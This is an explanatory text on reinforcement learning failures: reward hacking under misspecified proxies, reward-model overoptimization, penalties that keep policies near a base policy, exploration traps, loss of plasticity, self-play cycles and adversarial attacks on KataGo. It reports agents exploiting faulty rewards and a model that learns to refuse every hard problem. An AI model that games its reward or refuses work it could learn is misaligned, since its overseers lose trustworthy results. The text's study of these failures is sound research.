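"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" also reports experiments that varied agents' capability in ways other than network size. In Riverraid, the true reward combined survival with smooth movement, and the proxy reward gave too little weight to smoothness. Longer training raised both rewards at first, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward. (This isn't one of the paper's five failures, which it identified mainly by changing network size.) In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of acceleration left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. More widespread testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task.

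Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward too. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so it stayed alive without going anywhere.

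The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so the count of five in nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The count also depends on which reward they chose as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more, which the proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was based on cost to a patient with little money, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A doctor might well have chosen health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

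Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically, without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flagged large differences. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% of the time on one traffic task but only 45% of the time in the pandemic task, which is worse than guessing. Another scored 88% in the pandemic task and 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

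### When a model supplies the reward

In RLHF, the proxy is the score from a *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a language model optimises such a score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they replaced them with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They treated this model's score, which they called the *gold* score, as the true quality.

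The researchers used the gold reward model to pick the better of two answers in 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of them. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised the score from one of the proxy models, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling* (writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score). In both cases, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

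Simple formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the one at the start, then

best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β the growing loss, and both constants depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. For best-of-n, the score returns to its starting level at twice the distance to its own peak.

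Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before training and improved less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploit rewards more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both policies were fluent before reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues trained networks over a much wider range of sizes, some perhaps too small to find the exploit.

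Why does the gold score fall, rather than just level off? Gao and colleagues go through four versions of Goodhart's law from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: The proxy equals the truth plus random error, so choosing a high score partly means choosing a lucky error. In their simple model with normally distributed errors, this reduces the gain but never makes the true score fall.
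- *Extremal*: The policy moves to unusual answers, where the relationship the reward model learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data but not once they become very long.
- *Causal*: A feature goes along with quality without causing it, so producing more of it doesn't help.
- *Adversarial*: The policy actively manipulates the proxy.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that extremal effects cause most of the decline in true reward, and that the models tested were too weak to produce adversarial effects. Its formulas may break down for systems capable of manipulation.

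In these experiments, a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect was much like stopping training early. This can still be useful, since stopping near the peak gold score avoids the decline that follows, but the designers have to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings.

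*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't settle the exact shape. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the result depends on the number of comparisons.

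The gold score is also another model's output. If human judges misunderstand an answer or reward one that only looks good, a real reward model learns their mistakes too. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiment.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In all these cases, the proxy seemed reasonable for ordinary behaviour and failed once the agent did something unusual. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The definition uses a *base policy*, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind, such as ordinary human driving. For a language model, the base policy is the reference model. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the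 base policy.

This excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, and it gives a clear threshold for failure. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds are correlated with shorter journeys, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. The correlation breaks down when a policy parks cars on the side road, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues had already found that reward hacking can occur when the two rewards are strongly correlated, so an initial correlation alone does not prevent it.

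Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the policy for going where the base policy seldom goes. They measure this with an *occupancy measure* μ(s, a), the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The difference between the new policy and the base policy is their χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = average of [ μ_new(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) ] − 1

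The average is over the states and actions that the new policy visits. Suppose the base policy spends half its time in a certain set of situations. If the new policy spends all its time in that set, in the same proportions, every ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. If the new policy visits a situation that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite.

They proved that, for a proxy with correlation r,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

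Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees that the true reward has also improved. With r = 0.95, a gain of about 0.31 is enough. The designers can't observe the true reward during training, but they can train the agent to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ².

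The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state rather than occupancy measures, so it can miss small changes that add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by the KL measure, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also grows much faster than the KL penalty for very unusual behaviour. Calculating occupancy measures directly is impractical in large tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator network, as in a GAN, to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimate the divergence.

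They tested the method in five settings. Three were tasks from Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task, they treated the patient's health as the true reward and made the proxy favour lower insulin costs, roughly the reverse of the earlier study. The other two settings were RLHF, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

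| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

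Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty on occupancy prevented this in all five settings, and its largest advantage over the KL penalty was in the insulin task. In RLHF, each answer counts as one action, so penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. The χ² penalty's gain over KL in that setting was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could also hack the larger reward model, so they didn't train on it.

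For each method, these scores come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward among those the researchers tried. Real designers would have to choose the strength without seeing that reward. They could use the theory to pick a value, but they would first have to estimate the correlation r. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty, so a poor choice does less harm.

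### Does the penalty also block good strategies?

The penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is, regardless of whether it is harmful. A boat that found a faster, legitimate route through the race would receive the same kind of penalty as one that circled a target. If the base policy never took that route, χ² would be infinite and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

The pandemic results are consistent with this concern. Training on the true reward raised the score from −12.26 to −2.65, which shows that much better strategies existed. The χ² penalty in the table achieved only 11% of that improvement, and the best of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, a KL penalty on the states visited, achieved 21%. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the corresponding improvement. The shortfall in the pandemic task may be partly because the proxy left out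 political costs, and no penalty could give the agent that information.

A weaker penalty would allow more new strategies, but it would also allow more exploits, because the proxy score alone doesn't show which is which. A better base policy helps if the designers have one. In tasks that people already perform well, such as driving, staying close to human behaviour may limit performance only slightly. It limits performance more when training is meant to find something that nobody has tried.

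Designers can also collect new judgements as the policy changes and update the reward model on the unfamiliar behaviour before training continues. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a training run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The approach also depends on people being able to tell whether an unfamiliar strategy is good, which may be hardest for the strategies that differ most from their own.

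## Why do agents get stuck on poor or beatable strategies?

An agent can settle on a poor strategy even when its reward is sound. It learns only from what it tries, so it may never find the best strategy, or may abandon it after a few clumsy attempts. In a long training run, its network can also lose the ability to improve. In games against an opponent, an agent that practises against itself can become very strong against similar players and still lose to a weak player who uses an unfamiliar trick.

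### Rewards that are too rare

Rewards are *sparse* if the agent has to do many things right before it receives one. The usual example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method that explored by sometimes taking random actions, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

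*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) reports the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. The arm earned a reward only when it succeeded. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward.

Language models have this problem when a question is too hard for them. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 1% of its attempts, and GRPO samples eight answers at a time. The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

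1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077

In the other 92.3% of groups, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A group with one correct answer gives a strong learning signal, with an advantage of +2.65 for that answer and −0.38 for each of the seven wrong ones.

| Success rate per answer | Groups of 8 with a correct answer | Groups of 64 with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
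| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

At a 1% success rate, finding a correct answer takes about 100 attempts on average, regardless of group size. Training procedures can skip prompts whose answers all get the same score, which saves computation but doesn't make the hard problems any easier to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) cites attempts to learn from these "zero-variance prompts" instead.

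Agents can sometimes learn from a sparse reward. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes. In one experiment from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the only reward was for winning or losing the whole game. The agents reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play rates 0, a hand-written program that can defeat beginners rates about 100, and the version that beat the world champions rates 254. Playing against copies of themselves probably helped, because one side wins however badly both play.

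### Rewards that mislead

A *deceptive* reward leads the agent towards a dead end if it follows the reward one small improvement at a time. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for getting closer to a coffee machine. The robot may walk into a dead end near the machine and stay there, because every way out first takes it further away. Unlike in CoastRunners, the highest-scoring strategy is the right one, which is to reach the machine, but the agent has to accept lower scores for a while to find it.

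The maze agent that stopped moving because it kept hitting walls was caught in this kind of trap. A language model could fall into the same trap if designers gave it 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, attempting it scores −0.98 on average. When a group of eight answers contains four failed attempts and four refusals, each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each attempt −1. The model soon refuses every time. Refusing is the right choice if the model can't learn to solve the problem, but if it could have learned, it no longer gets any practice.

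OpenAI Five had a similar problem with Roshan, a powerful creature that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early in training, the agents were too weak to fight it. By the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. OpenAI solved this by setting Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes won.

The agents also moved as a group of five in one of the map's three lanes, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two. To discourage this, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to particular lanes and penalized it for leaving them. A later comparison with and without this rule showed little benefit, so the agents might have abandoned this strategy anyway.

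AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, started from human play to avoid such traps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first attempts with aircraft would lower its win rate, and it is extremely unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The researchers therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, they penalized it for moving away from the imitation policy, much as a KL penalty ties a language model to its reference model. In some games they also rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. These methods require records of skilled human play.

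### Searching for variety

Without human examples, designers can reward variety. In *novelty search*, an evolutionary method, the objective plays no part in deciding which candidates survive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that an objective can itself direct the search into dead ends. For a robot in a maze, the method works like this:

1. Run each candidate controller and record a short description of its behaviour, such as the place where the robot ended up.
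2. Measure how far this is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Make the next generation from the most novel candidates, with small random changes, and add some of their behaviours to the archive.
4. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the goal.

*NOVELEAT*, a student paper that combines novelty search with an objective, gives the novelty of a behaviour x as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ:

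ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

With k = 3 and neighbours 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2. A robot that ends up where hundreds of others have already been has a novelty close to zero, even if that spot is a dead end right beside the goal. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than searching for the objective, both in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

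Novelty search spends most of its effort on behaviours nobody wants. In a maze, the walls limit where an agent can end up, so searching for new places eventually leads to the goal. In a larger space, the search could keep finding new but useless behaviours almost indefinitely. Designers also have to choose how to describe behaviour, and a poor choice can hide the differences that matter.

*MAP-Elites* keeps the objective but makes each candidate compete only with similar ones. The designers choose a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide the range of each into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm copies a stored candidate, changes the copy slightly, tests it and finds the grid cell that matches its features. If that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, the algorithm stores the new candidate there instead. A short robot that walks moderately well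 can therefore stay in the grid even if every tall robot walks better.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced MAP-Elites, described its experimental data as preliminary. It cited another study that used the finished map as a store of good alternatives, from which a search for a new behaviour could start when the original stopped working. Such a store is also useful against mode collapse.

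The method needs many tests because the algorithm has to find and improve a candidate for each cell. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, tried to reduce the number of tests. They expected the best candidates from different cells to have much in common, even when they behave differently, and used this to guide the search.

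### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues' method, *Go-Explore*, addresses two reasons why exploration fails. One is *detachment*, where an agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent with a curiosity reward may explore half of a corridor, leave, and never return because the half it has already seen no longer earns a reward. The other is *derailment*, where random actions stop the agent from returning to the place it should explore from. If an agent has a 5% chance of making a random mistake at each step, it follows a 100-step route exactly in only 0.6% of attempts.

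Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, for example by loading a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, along with the actions that led to it. If the state is already there, keep the better of the two routes.

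An Atari game has too many screens to store, so the method shrinks each image until similar screens look the same and treats them as one cell. The stored routes are fragile, because a fixed list of button presses fails as soon as the game behaves a little differently. In a second stage, called *robustification*, the researchers add randomness to the game and train an ordinary policy with these routes as demonstrations.

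The resulting policies averaged 6,954 points in Pitfall, compared with 6,463 for an average human player and 0 for earlier algorithms under the same test conditions. In Montezuma's Revenge they averaged 43,791, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers defined cells by room, position and a few other facts about the game instead of shrunken images, the average rose to more than 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. In the robot arm task, where PPO had never earned a reward, policies trained with Go-Explore put the object on the right shelf in 99% of trials.

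These results depend on a simulator that can save and restore its exact state, which a physical robot can't do. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that trains a policy to return to stored states. Robustification takes so much compute that they ran it on only 11 of the 55 Atari games they explored.

### When the network stops learning

Better exploration can't help if the network no longer learns from what the agent finds. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the training data in reinforcement learning change as the policy improves, because the agent reaches new states and earns different returns. Networks that have to keep fitting new data can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*.

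Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied this in agents trained with PPO on six Atari games and four simulated walking or running tasks. They looked at the network's features, meaning the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each state, and used several measurements:

- *Feature rank*: the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. With a rank of 1, the features of all states lie along a single line.
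- *Dead neurons*: the number of neurons whose output hardly differs between states, or is always zero.
- *Capacity loss*: the error that remains when a copy of the network trains for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialized network. A rising error means that the network has become worse at learning something new.

The policy network's feature rank fell in five of the six games. The researchers also trained policies on four other tasks, using two types of neuron for each, and the rank fell in seven of those eight combinations. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four other tasks. More training passes on each batch of rollouts made the collapse happen sooner, but in the game Phoenix it happened with every setting if training went on long enough.

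The collapsed policies had high entropy, so someone monitoring entropy alone would have missed the problem. Nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer had died, so the network produced the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. The agents did not recover, because by then the network had also lost much of its ability to learn.

PPO has a safeguard that ought to prevent such sudden damage. It compares the new policy with the one that collected the batch, using the ratio

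π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If an action did better than average, *clipping* stops an example of it from raising the action's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one reaches 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. But clipping applies to each state separately, and in a collapsed network, an update for one state also changes the action probabilities in others. Moalla and colleagues show this with a small model in which a single feature describes every state.

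For example, suppose the feature is 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in both. Training raises the probability of the first action. It reaches the limit of 0.6 in state y first, and examples from y stop contributing to the update. Examples from x keep contributing until the probability in x is also 0.6. Because both states share the feature, these updates also raise the probability in y to 0.69, an increase of 38% instead of the permitted 20%.

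The most consistent remedy was a penalty on changes to the network's internal values. *Proximal Feature Optimization* adds the average of

‖ φ_new(s) − φ_old(s) ‖²

to the training loss, where φ is the list of inputs to the neurons in the last hidden layer. It raised the feature rank and prevented collapse in the two Atari games where the researchers report its effects most fully. Another option was to let the policy share most of its layers with the critic, the network that estimates returns. This helped in games with frequent rewards, but with sparse rewards the critic's own features collapsed and damaged the policy too.

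Dohare and colleagues had already found that PPO agents can lose performance in long runs, which they attributed partly to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. If gradients jump from near zero to a steady high level, updates are about 6.5 times their normal size after ten steps, because the second average rises more slowly. Dohare and colleagues recommended making the second average adapt as fast as the first. When Moalla and colleagues tried this, it improved the features in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse.

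The same group proposed a more direct remedy, *continual backpropagation*, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). It keeps resetting selected units in the network to fresh starting values during normal training. The method maintained plasticity over thousands of successive image-recognition tasks, but the paper's reinforcement learning experiment was preliminary.

Moalla and colleagues tested fairly small networks that used neither the transformer design behind large language models nor common stabilizing techniques such as normalization layers. Their results don't show how often large language models lose plasticity during reinforcement learning.

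### Going round in circles

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the current policy plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Against this policy, the average scores are

paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0

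scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an almost balanced policy that slightly favors rock is to play paper every time. If each new version of an agent plays the best reply to the previous one, the next versions play scissors, then rock, then paper again. From then on, each version beats the one before it in every game but is no better than the one three steps earlier. The win rate during training doesn't reveal this cycle, because two copies of the same agent win equally often at every stage.

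A policy that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each can't be exploited, because every opponent averages 0 against it. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. One way to approach it is *fictitious self-play*, in which the agent trains against an even mixture of all its past versions. Once the three moves are equally common in that mixture, no reply does better than any other. Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to the latest version, which may still play only paper.

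OpenAI Five used a partial version of this idea. Its agents played 80% of their games against the latest version and 20% against past ones. OpenAI wanted to avoid what it called "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle a variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the probability pᵢ of choosing it was proportional to e^(qᵢ). When the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell:

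qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N·pᵢ)

N is the number of past versions. The agents therefore played more often against the opponents they still struggled to beat. OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams at a major tournament in August 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, in both games in April 2019.

AlphaStar trained some agents only to find weaknesses in others. Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of twelve agents and saved copies during training, which brought the number of different players to almost 900. The three *main agents*, one for each of the game's races, trained against themselves and past players, with more games against those that often beat them. Three *main exploiters* played only against the current main agents to find ways to beat them. Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The researchers regularly reset the exploiters to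 the policy that imitated human players so that the exploiters would find different attacks.

In a smaller experiment, plain self-play produced agents with a high rating but a worse record against their own past versions. In the full league, the main exploiters performed worse over time, which suggests that the main agents had become harder to exploit. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. But they played online under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that the ranking doesn't measure how they would do against people who could play them repeatedly and study their weaknesses. Training used 32 specialized chips for each of the twelve agents over 44 days.

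### How a weak player can beat KataGo

The Go program KataGo learned by self-play and is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This *adversary* played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its moves. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

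The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is already enough for KataGo to play well beyond human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

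KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. Later versions defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence in newer versions of KataGo and also tried two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because the convolutional network works on small patches of the board at a time, which might have caused the blindness to large rings. They trained new attackers against each defence.

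| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
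| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the elongated ring won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Each defender also quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against. But it did not learn the general idea of a ring, so another variant worked, even though people find all the variants about equally easy to stop. The attacks often took little computation to train; the one that made KataGo give away stones, for example, took 6% as much as training the defender.

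Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An agent that only plays opponents with the same blind spot may never see anyone exploit it. Their transformer experiment rules out convolutional networks as the only cause, but it doesn't prove that self-play is responsible, because the transformer was trained much like KataGo. They propose leagues and similar methods as possible solutions but did not test them in Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of Go programs.

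Methods of finding weaknesses that use less computation could help, because the attackers in the nine-round defence took 18 times as much as the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method in the same family as MAP-Elites, which searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent plays badly and doesn't need to train an adversary.

### Self-play in language models

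Language models can also train by self-play. In a system called AZR, a *proposer* makes up problems and a *solver* answers them, and the same model normally learns both roles. This approach needs no problems written by people, but the model's training depends on how varied its own problems are.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked the entropy of AZR's next-token choices in coding models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell in both models, at different rates. It stayed higher in the smaller model when the researchers stopped updating the proposer. The researchers suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model and speeds up the collapse.

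Entropy also falls in ordinary RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play is worse. The fall may just mean that the model has become more certain of correct answers. It also isn't evidence of a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, because a correct answer to a maths problem stays correct whatever the proposer does next.

The variety of the questions may matter more than the entropy of the answers. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies "Diversity Illusion", in which questions appear more varied than they are, as a key way self-play for reasoning collapses. For instance, a proposer might change the names and numbers in a problem while the solver keeps practising the same method. The paper's remedy uses a memory of earlier questions to penalise repetition, and measures diversity by skills so that new wording alone doesn't count. *R-Diverse* reports that models trained this way kept improving.

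## Why does a policy drop solutions that are equally good?

A policy can also lose good solutions it already has, as the maze agent with four equal exits did. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the collapse to maximising average reward, others to the KL penalty, and others, in an older argument, to the formula for the advantage. A question with three possible answers is enough to test much of what they claim.

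### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Suppose answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The model starts by giving A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. In a group of ten answers with exactly these proportions, GRPO gives every A and every B an advantage of +1. But the group contains three As and only two Bs, so A gets more upward pushes in total.

To follow this over many updates, give each answer a score z and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

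p_A = exp(z_A) / ( exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) )

Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. With exact averages instead of random samples, and very small steps, the scores of the two correct answers grow at the rates

dz_A/dt = p_A · p_C

dz_B/dt = p_B · p_C

The factor p_C is the advantage of a correct answer, which is its reward of 1 minus the average reward of 1 − p_C. The log-odds of A over B, log(p_A / p_B), equal z_A − z_B, so they grow at the rate

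p_C · (p_A − p_B)

A's lead therefore widens as long as the model makes mistakes. These equations also keep exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) constant. If the starting scores are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, the difference is 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. As A's score rises without limit, exp(−z_A) shrinks towards zero, but exp(−z_B) can never fall below 1.67, which puts a ceiling on B's score.

| Success rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | A's share of correct answers |
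|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 69% |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| 99.99% | 97% | 2.5% | 97% |

B gains at first, because both correct answers take probability from C. It loses ground later, when C has little left to give.

The narrowing slows down as mistakes become rare. Late in training, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows with the square root of training time, so making it ten times larger takes about a hundred times as long. A tiny initial lead also takes a very long time to matter. If A started at 25.1% and B at 24.9%, A would become twice as likely as B only once the model made about one mistake in 700,000 answers.

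The outcome also depends on the update rule. The *natural gradient* adjusts each step for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities, which removes the factors p_A and p_B from the growth rates. Both scores then rise at the rate p_C, and the split between A and B stays at 60 to 40 as the success rate rises. Adam also keeps this split in this example, because it divides each gradient by that gradient's recent size, which cancels A's advantage. A real language model has no separate score for each answer. The same weights affect all of the answers, so neither rule guarantees a constant split.

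### Luck that adds up

In practice, training uses random samples, which can make a policy favor one of two answers that started out equally likely. Suppose A and B are the only correct answers, the policy is equally likely to produce either, and six of the eight samples in a group are correct. Three of each will appear in 31% of such groups. In the other 69%, one answer appears more often by chance, so it receives more updates that raise its probability.

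The next group is sampled from the changed policy, and the reward does not restore the old balance between equally good solutions. Chance differences therefore accumulate as in a random walk, even under the natural gradient. Smaller steps and larger groups reduce this drift because more of the chance differences average out for the same amount of progress.

An answer that becomes rare is unlikely to recover. If B falls to 1%, most groups of eight sampled answers contain no B and so don't raise its probability, while any group that contains both an A and a mistake still raises A's.

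### Does maximising average reward make collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that it does. Their theorem is a general form of the growth rate above. For any two outcomes i and j with advantages a_i and a_j,

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

The outcome with the largest product of probability and advantage gains most, which tends to make that product larger still. Some researchers conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

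The equation is correct for exact gradient ascent on softmax scores, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. In the three-answer example, changing only the optimisation algorithm is enough to keep the split at 60 to 40. The paper also says that the odds between outcomes diverge exponentially, which would be true if the gap between the two products stayed the same, but with equal rewards the gap shrinks as mistakes disappear. The theorem doesn't cover regularisation, because it assumes that the objective is average reward alone. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus adds its own terms to the equation, and their effect depends on their strength.

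The remedy doesn't depend on these broader claims. *Inverse probability scaling* divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which the method estimates from how often the outcome appears in the group. In the group of ten, each A then earns 1/0.3 = 3.33 and each B earns 1/0.2 = 5. After subtracting the group average of 2, the three A's contribute 3 × 1.33 = 4 and the two B's contribute 2 × 3 = 6, so B catches up. In the exact version, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

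p_i = r_i / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

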